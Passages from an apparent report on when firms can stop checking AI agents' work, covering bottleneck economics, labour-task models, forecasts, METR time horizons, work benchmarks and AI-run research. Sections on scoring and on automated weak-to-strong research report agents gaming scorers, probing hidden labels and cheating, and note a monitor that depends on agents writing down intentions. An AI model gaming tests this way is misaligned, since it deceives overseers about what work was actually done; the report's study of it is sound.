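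Which version is more realistic depends on how people and firms check. A rule that a person must approve every change is all or nothing. Lijo's one experiment, in which an AI reviewer checked figures in short business briefs, also found all-or-nothing behaviour. When the reviewer was told the true error rate of the AI that had drafted the briefs, it checked nearly everything or nearly nothing, and switched close to the break-even point. When it was told that the error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in a brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment had no human subjects, so it supports the all-or-nothing version only for firms that use AI reviewers.

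Underestimating p, the AI's error rate, does more harm than overestimating it. Using the same times for each step, a checker who underestimates p tenfold appears to save about 12 minutes per task but loses about 33 once somebody has dealt with the missed errors, while one who overestimates it tenfold loses about seven. An operator can learn the true rate only by checking. Lijo calculates that being 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.85% takes 352 drafts in a row without an error. For the shop's threshold of 6.25%, 47 are enough, but an agent that succeeds 95% of the time would produce such a run only about one time in eleven.

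The formula leaves out this value of information. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), which models how often to interrupt an agent during a long task, makes the point that once errors become rare, checking mostly keeps people's trust in line with the agent's real reliability. The shop could check one change in twenty, at an average cost of $5 per task, and would notice if a new model made things worse. This is a good reason to keep checking some changes, but the shop could still check far fewer.

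### The slow part of the work

Dropping a check saves time as well as money, and it saves relatively more as agents get faster. Suppose AI does a share a of a job s times faster and the rest takes as long as before. A job that used to take one day now takes (1 − a) + a/s days, so the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

By Amdahl's law, S is about 3.6 when a = 0.8 and s = 10. Even infinitely fast AI could not push S above 5, because people would still do a fifth of the original work. At S = 3.6, that fifth takes up 71% of the working time.

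When OpenAI announced GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks, it said AI models were roughly 100 times as fast as human experts. Lijo calculates that if an expert reviews every output, review time alone limits the speed-up from GPT-5, a 2025 model, to a factor of 3.6. The GDPval paper, which also counts the time the expert spends redoing failed work, reports a speed-up of 1.12 to 1.39.

Once AI is fast, a firm gains more by giving it the remaining work than by making it faster. In the example, making AI a hundred times faster instead of ten raises S only from 3.6 to 4.8. Keeping AI at ten times faster and giving it half of the remaining fifth of the work raises S to 5.3 and the ceiling from 5 to 10. If AI does all the work at that speed, there is no ceiling and the whole job goes ten times faster.

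The makeup of the remaining fifth therefore matters a great deal. Some of it may be work that AI cannot do yet, which will shrink as models improve. Some may be time spent waiting on physical processes, such as a clinical trial that follows patients for years, and letting AI act alone would not shorten that wait. The rest is choosing and approving, which people do partly because they want to stay in charge. As the other two parts shrink, choosing and approving become the main source of delay, and the pressure to hand them over is greatest when they are the last things people still do.

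The formula treats the job as a fixed list of steps, but real jobs change. Faster coding may produce more code to review, which would increase the human share. A firm may also redesign the job so that it needs fewer approvals.

### Tasks that people lose and tasks that they gain

The standard economic account of automation divides production into tasks, each done by either people or machines. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) models three ways technology affects workers. Automation moves tasks from people to machines, which reduces the share of income that goes to wages (the displacement effect). It also makes production cheaper, so the economy grows and demand rises for the work people still do. Finally, technology creates new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines (the reinstatement effect).

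A simplified example shows how these effects work against each other. Suppose an economy spends equal amounts on 100 tasks and people do 60 of them, so wages make up 60% of income. If AI takes over ten of those 60 tasks, the wage share falls to 50%. Workers as a group still earn more than before if total income has grown by more than a fifth. If ten new tasks for people then replace ten old ones that machines did, the wage share returns to 60%.

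New tasks have been important historically. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by Autor and colleagues that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018, and 74% of professionals, had job titles that did not exist in 1940. New tasks can take a long time to arrive. Job titles added during the previous decade accounted for 3.8% of labour in 1990, thirteen years after the first mass-market personal computers, and 11.4% in 2000. But the measurements are fragile. Lin used a different catalogue of job titles and found that the share in new work fell from 8.2% to 4.4% between those years.

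Acemoglu and Restrepo find that the balance has worsened. They attribute slower employment growth over the three decades before their paper to faster displacement (especially in manufacturing), fewer new tasks and slower productivity growth. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), which applies the model to rapid AI adoption, adds that new tasks depend on training, regulation and reorganisation, which move more slowly than the technology.

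This paper expects AI to create new tasks, including overseeing AI systems and verifying their work. The checking model predicts that firms will drop these tasks as agents improve. If so, lasting new work for people has to come from somewhere else. The model doesn't guarantee such work, since people need an advantage over machines in the new tasks, and a general-purpose AI might learn a new task as quickly as a person does. The argument that institutions will stop depending on people requires automation to take over new tasks as well as old ones.

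### Agents that advise and agents that work alone

*Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) models who supervises whom, which the task model leaves out. In its economy, less knowledgeable people become workers, who attempt routine tasks, and more knowledgeable people become solvers, who spend their time on the problems that workers bring to them. This arrangement keeps solvers away from routine work, and their time limits output.

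AI then enters the model as a supply of agents with identical knowledge. Autonomous agents can do anything a person with that knowledge could do, so they can attempt tasks or act as solvers. Non-autonomous agents can only give advice, either because the technology is limited or because a regulator forbids more. The model assumes that computing power is plentiful compared with human time.

The most knowledgeable people gain most from autonomous agents, because they can put a team of them to work. In one worked example, helping with a problem takes half as long as attempting a task, and the AI can solve 42.5% of problems. Each agent then needs help with 57.5% of its tasks, so one expert has time to help about 3.5 agents. An expert who can solve every problem therefore completes about 3.5 tasks in the time it would take to do one alone. After paying for computing power, the expert keeps the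 value of two tasks.

For the least knowledgeable workers, the result depends on how much the autonomous agents know. If the agents know only as much as a fairly weak human worker, they compete for routine tasks, and the best solvers stop helping human workers and supervise agents instead. The least knowledgeable workers then have to take their problems to less knowledgeable solvers than before, and they earn less. Above a certain level of AI knowledge, these workers gain, as do the most knowledgeable people, and the losers are in between. If the agents know as much as human solvers, workers can take their problems to the agents. Somebody whose knowledge equals the AI's always loses, because the AI is a perfect substitute for them.

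If AI agents are not autonomous, they can give advice but cannot take over anyone's routine tasks. Advice becomes nearly free, because there is more computing power than is needed to advise everyone who wants it. The least knowledgeable people therefore do better than they would with autonomous agents or no AI. The most knowledgeable do worse than with autonomous agents, because they have no agents to supervise and may have to compete with AI to give advice. Total output is also lower than with autonomous agents, because some computing power lies idle. A regulator who forbids AI to work alone thus accepts lower output in exchange for less inequality.

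Two assumptions limit what the model can show about control. The first is that an agent asks for help whenever it cannot solve a problem. Real agents also submit wrong work that looks finished, and the model leaves out the resulting losses. If these losses were large enough, unsupervised agents could produce less value than advisers. The second assumption is that AI knows less than the most knowledgeable people, who gain from autonomous agents only while those agents need their help. When Ide and Talamàs instead let the AI solve every problem, these people lose as well.

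### The case that organisations set the pace

None of these models predicts how many years the changes will take. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet. They call even transformative technologies like these "normal" because their effects came through slow, ordinary human adaptation. In Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan gave a time scale of decades, not months or years.

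Narayanan makes the argument most fully in a conference talk, published in AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). It divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages. Models gain abilities, companies build products from them, early users learn what works, and finally organisations, laws and professions adapt. The last stage is the slowest, and Narayanan thinks it has hardly begun even in software engineering.

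Factory electrification is the main historical example. In a steam-powered factory, one big engine drove every machine through belts and gears. Owners first swapped that engine for an electric one and gained little. The large gains came when they rebuilt factories around the assembly line, with power wherever they needed it, and changed how they trained and hired workers, a process that took about 40 years.

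Narayanan's second explanation for slow adoption is that the people who hold back may have good reasons. Over roughly two years, the accuracy of leading agents rose dramatically, but their reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points in his team's tests. Reliability includes doing the same task equally well every time, coping with small changes and recognising one's own failures. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a firm could let it do those tasks unsupervised. But if it fails unpredictably three times in ten, the firm would have to supervise it on anything important.

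Even reliable agents would speed up only part of a job. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. Writing the code was perhaps a third of the work before AI. With a = 1/3 and s = 10, the bottleneck formula gives an overall speed-up of 1.4, and no increase in s could raise it above 1.5. Narayanan thinks that deciding and delivering are, if anything, growing, and that people who do cognitive work will become something like crane operators, who stay in control while the machine does the heavy lifting.

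Radiology is the favourite example of this view's defenders. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years, but the number of radiologists has since grown. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes a June 2026 interview in which Hinton explained his error. He said that cheaper readings led to more scans because demand for healthcare is elastic. He had also pictured all radiologists as being like one former student, who read scans all day and never talked to people. By Hinton's account, AI is now taking over the reading of scans, but a radiologist's job involved more than that.

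Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep the thesis but reject a complacent reading of it. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to verify, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. They think analysis should start from the bottlenecks. If clinical trials delay new drugs, the next question is whether regulators could allow some tests to be run on computer simulations instead. But competition can also remove the bottlenecks that people can remove on purpose, and some of these are the approvals through which people exercise control. Henry Farrell's essay *Understanding AI as a social technology*, published in Programmable Mutter, makes the related point that adaptation is slow because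 it involves political struggle over which changes should happen and who benefits from them.

The position holds that change will take decades and that people will stay in control of the machines, but these claims are independent. The history of electricity supports the first fairly well. It is no evidence for the second, because electric motors were never used to decide what a factory should make. Gradual disempowerment could still happen over 40 years. Slow change would give legislators and unions more time to respond, which would help a lot, but only if they used it. Narayanan also qualifies the first claim, saying that the framework holds unless something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern.

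### How the forecasts have fared

If organisations set the pace of change, forecasts of AI's abilities and forecasts of its effects should be wrong in different ways. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of predictions, including some of Todd's own. Most people had expected too little progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

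The predictions that Todd scored concern different things:

| Subject | Kind of forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Capability | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Capability | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Capability | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
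| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | Capability | Median AI researcher: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Adoption | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Adoption | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Economic effect | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

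The forecasts that were furthest off were all about capability. Todd's predictions for the two tests were more optimistic than most but still far too low. Forecasts of adoption were too low by much less, and the forecast of little visible effect on the whole economy was right. Richard Hanania's *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* also distinguishes the prediction that AI will improve very fast, which has proved correct, from the prediction that it will transform the world, which has not come true so far.

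Todd gives two reasons for having guessed too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so Todd often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Todd also misread the curves. On many benchmarks a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a low score can be closer to a high one than it looks.

"Almost everyone" is too strong, though. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast in its survey was mostly close to the actual result. Respondents expected 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. But they were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. Forecasters' accuracy thus varies by group and by year, and 2026 was much harder to predict than 2025.

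Both sides can cite this record as support. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this gap between capability and effect. A defender of faster change can reply that the gap is only a short delay, because 18 months is not long enough to distinguish a two-year lag from a twenty-year one. Revenue is a reason not to assume that adoption must be slow. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and may lose control of the result within a few years, projected revenue of $38 billion a year for the largest AI company by September 2026, whereas Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

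None of the predictions in Todd's list is about delegation. Revenue measures how much firms and individuals spend on AI, and the share of assisted tasks measures how widely they use it. A bank that requires human approval for every payment its AI agents prepare may spend as much on them as a bank that lets them make payments without approval.

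## Tests of how much work AI systems can finish alone

The rule for when a firm stops checking depends on an agent's success rate, which varies with the task. An agent that almost always fixes a spelling mistake on a button may usually fail to rebuild a checkout page. A firm therefore needs to know how fast success falls as tasks get bigger. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, proposed a way to measure this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The paper measures the size of a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

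### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can score.
2. It pays skilled professionals to do them as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
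3. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
4. METR fits a curve that links the agent's chance of success to the length of the task.
5. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the 50% time horizon, and the length at which it crosses 80% is the 80% time horizon.

The curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for a success rate of 80% gives the 80% horizon, h × (1/4)^(1/β), so both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers. In a January 2026 note on the method's limits, METR warned that, as a result, an agent that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

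A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents that succeed are usually several times faster than people, and how long they run in real use is a separate question. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, and the chance of success on each task can be much higher or lower. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

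The scores also depend on human checking. Agents sometimes pass a task by exploiting the scoring program, so METR's staff review suspicious runs and correct the results. An operator who relied on the program alone would count those false passes as finished work.

### The trend, and where the scale runs out

The time horizons of leading models have grown from seconds to a working day or more. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates up to February 2026, and METR added an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview in May.

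| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The 2025 paper found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. After enlarging its task set from 170 to 228 tasks, METR estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or a little over four months.

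The estimate for Mythos Preview has a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, or about one to seven working days. The interval is wide because the test has too few tasks that the model fails, and these are needed to estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. No task is longer than 30 hours, so the upper end of the interval exceeds the length of any task the model attempted. METR labels all measurements above 16 hours on this task set unreliable.

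Because there are so few hard tasks, small choices of method have large effects on the estimated horizon. In March 2026 METR recalculated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 without the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the set, and it fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The drop came almost entirely from a handful of machine-learning problems on which this model did very well. Fitting other reasonable curves to the results lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%. The measurements of how long people take to finish the tasks are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length.

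These errors do not all bias the estimates in the same direction. METR ignores failed human attempts, although someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task probably takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted those attempts and found horizons 28% to 47% longer. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of that analysis. This is expected, because an error that lengthens all tasks by the same factor also lengthens every model's horizon by that factor, which doesn't affect the growth rate. The growth rate would be wrong if METR had given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

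A steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises with length again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models passed through the easier range in 2023 and 2024, so some of the apparent speed of progress in those years came from measuring ability by task length.

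METR has since added tasks that would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe its November 2026 update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and find that measuring these capabilities is also becoming more difficult. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgment, including research judgment, than at coding.

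### Long tasks and reliable work

A firm that wants to stop checking an agent's work needs a much higher success rate than 50%. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task. Its success rate then halves with every h hours of task length:

p(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

Such an agent with a 16-hour horizon succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of up to 14 minutes. The online shop's checks stopped being worth their cost at a success rate of 93.75%. The agent reaches that rate on tasks of up to an hour and a half.

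METR's own figures are less favourable. Equal risk at every moment would give Claude Opus 4.6, with its 12-hour horizon, an 80% horizon of nearly four hours. METR's curve puts it at a little over one hour. A β of about 0.6 reproduces both of METR's figures, and with it the formula can be carried on to higher success rates:

| Success rate | Equal risk, 16-hour horizon | Equal risk, 12-hour horizon | METR's curve, 12-hour horizon |
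|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 3 hours 52 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes |
| 93.75% | 1 hour 29 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes | about 8 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 10 minutes | about 20 seconds |

So with the same 12-hour horizon, the shop would leave repairs of up to an hour unchecked on one assumption and up to eight minutes on the other. The bottom rows extend METR's curve well past what its data support, and the curve probably understates reliability because it fits poorly when a model does well on long tasks but occasionally fails a trivial one. METR showed this by changing the Opus 4.6 data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this record was strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Most of the disagreement between the two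 curves therefore comes from rare failures on short tasks, which are the failures that matter to someone deciding whether to stop checking.

An agent can lengthen its 50% horizon by learning new kinds of work, but to reach 99% it has to stop making rare mistakes in work it can already do. OpenAI's agents had a 46% success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, and OpenAI estimated 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. If the risk of failure were equal at every moment, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, lowering it to about 21%. The smaller drop suggests that much of the failure depends on the kind of task rather than its length, so cutting the work into shorter pieces would not remove it.

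Nobody has measured a 99% horizon. METR calculates that measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, which is more than its whole set contained. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be broken, because a perfect agent would look only 98% reliable on a test with 2% broken tasks. METR expects horizons at high success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon. If they double every four months, a 99% horizon of 14 minutes would take about two years to reach 16 hours. Firms that need 99% reliability on tasks of a given length would therefore get it well after the news that agents can complete such tasks half the time.

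### Freelance projects, office work and repeated edits

Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR estimates that they are similar in mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter when an agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Other groups have therefore built tests from paid work in many occupations.

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in nine sectors. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts in the same occupation compare the AI's result with a professional's, without knowing which is which. In September 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

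The share of comparisons an agent wins or ties against professionals doesn't measure how often it completes a task successfully. Two equally good professionals compared against each other would each win or tie at least half the time, and a narrow loss counts the same as a dangerous error. An agent that wins or ties 83% of comparisons could be safe to leave alone if its losses were matters of style, but not if one in ten of those losses involved giving a patient the wrong dose.

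The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published in October 2025, sets a harder standard. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. Half of them had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time, Manus, passed on 2.5% of projects. Many of the failed projects had incomplete or damaged files, or the work was plainly unprofessional.

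The two tests appeared within about five weeks of each other, yet the best score was nearly 50% on GDPval and 2.5% on the freelance projects. Much of the difference comes from the kind of work tested. Most GDPval tasks end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, while many of the freelance projects need drawings, sound or three-dimensional models, in which an agent has to see or hear that something is wrong. The freelance projects were also longer, and a client will not accept an animation that is only mostly finished. Models have improved a great deal since, so the 2.5% is out of date, but the gap shows how much scores on "professional work" depend on which tasks are chosen.

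DELEGATE-52, from Microsoft Research, tests what happens to a document when somebody repeatedly hands it to an AI system, which the other two tests leave out. It covers 52 professional fields, from programming to crystallography and music notation. Each editing instruction is paired with another that undoes it. For instance, an AI system might split an accounts file into one file per category and then merge the files again. After both edits the document should match the original, so a program can measure the damage without anybody writing a correct answer. Ten such pairs make 20 edits.

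In results from April 2026, the best models of the time (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) corrupted an average of about 25% of a document's content by the end of a series of edits. That averages out to 1.4% per edit, but most of the damage came from occasional severe errors. Giving the models software tools did not reduce the damage, and larger documents and irrelevant extra files increased it.

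The pairs of opposite edits are artificial, since few people split a file only to merge it again. A real user would also probably notice if a quarter of the accounts disappeared. But the test comes closest to the situation of a firm that has stopped reading intermediate results. In the checking model, it bears on both the success rate and the share of failures that a check would catch. An error that raises no warning in the middle of a long file is hard to catch, and each later edit builds on it.

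For a more recent test, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them met the standard that Epoch AI sets for its employees, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index of AI capabilities. One small research organisation does not represent the whole economy, but it knows what work it would accept from its own staff, while the makers of a general benchmark have to guess what an employer would accept.

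### How much money an agent can use well

None of these scores takes full account of cost. An agent that spends $10,000 on computing to finish a $500 job would still pass. In July 2026 METR proposed a measure that includes cost, called the expenditure horizon. It applies to problems where the goal is to improve a number, such as the time a program takes to run. The horizon is the budget at which an agent and people would achieve the same improvement, and the agent gives better value than people only below that budget.

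METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. By March 2026 the record was under 86 seconds. Two prolific contributors told METR how long their improvements had taken, which came to about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then started six agent runs from the March record and let the agents pay for experiments as well as for their own computing.

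After more than $10,000 of spending, the estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to about $3,000. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random variation that the agents had treated as improvement, and they disappeared when METR re-ran the programs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real gains. A horizon of $3,000 corresponds to an improvement of about 1.2%. With $10,000, the expected improvement is about 4% for people and less for the agent.

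An agent can beat people with $3,000 and still lose to them with $12,000, even if it is run four times. METR explains this by comparing the work to apple-picking. The agent picks the lower branches quickly and cheaply but can't reach higher, so sending it back to the same tree brings little more. People pick more slowly but can reach the higher branches. A firm should therefore switch to people even before the expenditure horizon, as soon as another dollar spent on the agent would buy less than a dollar spent on people.

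The time horizon uses a pass or fail at a fixed difficulty to show whether an agent can do a job at all. The expenditure horizon, where the two cost curves cross, shows how much of a budget a firm would sensibly give the agent. If an agent's returns never fell below people's, the curves would not cross and there would be no expenditure horizon. METR notes that if this held across frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

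NanoGPT suits agents in some ways, because progress is easy to measure and results take minutes to check. METR also does not know whether AI companies have trained their models on this contest. Such training would make an agent look better at first but run out of improvements sooner. The test compares agents with people working without them, although a person using an agent may do better than either alone. Models stronger than GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 have appeared since.

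### What the tests leave out

The sharpest criticism of time horizons is that they exaggerate what AI systems can do. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's chart, and forecasts built on it, with the companies' own data. OpenAI's agents reached their 46% in October 2026, months after METR had put a model's horizon at 16 hours or more. Naam adds that the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

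Some of this gap arises because METR times people who have never seen the project before. It describes its two-hour tasks as what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. A researcher who knows the code might finish the same task in a fraction of the time, so a task that takes that researcher two hours would count as longer on METR's scale. Naam's criticism is right about anyone who reads a 16-hour horizon as two days of an experienced employee's work. It is weaker as evidence that progress has stalled, because between March and October OpenAI's success rate doubled on the two-to-four-hour tasks and more than doubled on the longer ones.

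The rest of the gap comes from what a test must leave out to give a clear score. At work, as Lee points out, it is sometimes unclear what needs doing, goals change along the way, and people may disagree about whether the job was done well. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Code can also pass every automatic test and still be something no colleague would want to maintain, and agents' scores dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using an automatic test.

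The tests also mostly leave out working with other people. As of January 2026, no task in METR's set required the agent to go back and forth with a person, although most projects that last months depend on cooperation. METR therefore could not say whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with regular advice from a manager or with none, and those are very different amounts of autonomy.

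Tests also provide almost no information about how much harm an agent's failures would do, although they can estimate how often it fails. A test ends when the agent stops, nobody uses the result, and the next attempt starts from a clean copy. Outside a test, a faulty change to payment code can affect what real customers are charged, and other programmers may build on it before anyone finds the fault.

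Finally, people choose the task before the agent starts. METR's staff, the freelancer's client or the organisers of a speedrun make the planning decisions about what is worth doing and usually about what counts as finished. A perfect score on all of these tests would show that an agent can execute a great many jobs, but a company could still have no evidence about whether to let it choose which job to do next.

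## Research carried out by AI systems

A research project has five parts: choosing a problem, designing experiments, running them, interpreting the results and checking the conclusion. Running experiments mainly involves execution decisions, while the other parts include planning decisions about what to do next. In a series of projects published during 2026, AI systems did most of the designing, running and interpreting. People still chose nearly all the problems and usually built the checks on the conclusions.

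### Making a program faster

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. People choose the goal, the starting code and the checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and uses the results to decide what to change next.

Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

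The possible speed-up depends on how much waste the starting code contains, so the 52-fold figure is not a forecast for real training runs. Comparing models with each other is safer, since they all started from the same code. The comparison with a person is rougher because the human figure covers at most one working day, and a person with a week might achieve a speed-up well above fourfold.

### Nine agents on an open problem

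An open problem in AI safety is whether a weak supervisor can bring out the full ability of a stronger AI model. People may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and experiments on small models can imitate that situation. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a small language model as a teacher that labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a larger model as a student that learns from those labels.

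The score is the share of the performance gap that a method recovers:

(s − w) / (c − w)

Here w is the teacher's performance, c is the student's performance after training on correct labels, and s is the student's performance after training with the method under test. If w is 60% accuracy and c is 80%, a method that raises s to 70% recovers half the gap between w and c.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 23%. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for a combined 800 hours over five days and reached 97%. Computing and model use cost about $18,000.

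People chose the problem, the two models and the data. They also wrote the scoring rule and put it on a separate server, so that the agents could submit answers without seeing the correct labels. The agents proposed ideas, designed and ran the experiments, interpreted the results and shared their findings on a forum.

People also made a small but important contribution by giving each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction, such as reweighting the training data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the researchers had, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Agents given a detailed, fixed sequence of steps did worse than agents that could plan their own work, because the latter ran small experiments before committing to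 large ones.

The gap between 23% and 97% overstates the agents' advantage over people. The two researchers were tuning known methods, while the agents had far more working hours and were free to invent new ones. The agents could also submit as many answers as they liked, and some used the scores to pick runs that had done well by chance. Others cheated. On a set of mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and ignored the teacher. Some worked out the correct label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and they disqualified the entries they caught.

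A method that solves the problem should also work on new data and models. The agents had developed their methods on data about which of two chat answers people prefer. On new data, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in programming. The second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at programming. The researchers also tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model that Anthropic sells, and it improved the result by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. That trial covered only one method and used a simple way of reading the model's preferences, so it is weak evidence that such methods cannot transfer. Wen and colleagues do think that the agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they work with.

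In an August 2026 follow-up, Anthropic had agents train small models to behave better in ten areas, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). This time, the best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. People again chose the areas and the tests.

Anthropic also asked 28 safety researchers for methods. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for the human proposals. But the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents made more than 150 attempts in a single run. Much of the agents' success came from repetition. On sycophancy, 98% of their proposals were versions of one published technique.

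Cheating was less common in the follow-up. An AI monitor read about 1,600 transcripts and found attempts in 39, or 2.4%. The monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, where intentions to cheat still tend to show up, so it would catch fewer attempts if future models stopped writing those intentions down.

### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers repeatedly decide what to try next during a project. Anthropic tested how well AI models make this decision, using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed various AI models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the AI's suggestion or the researcher's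 choice was better.

Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and those from Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. People had chosen the problems and carried out the sessions with Claude's help. In the test itself, AI proposed a single step and AI graded it.

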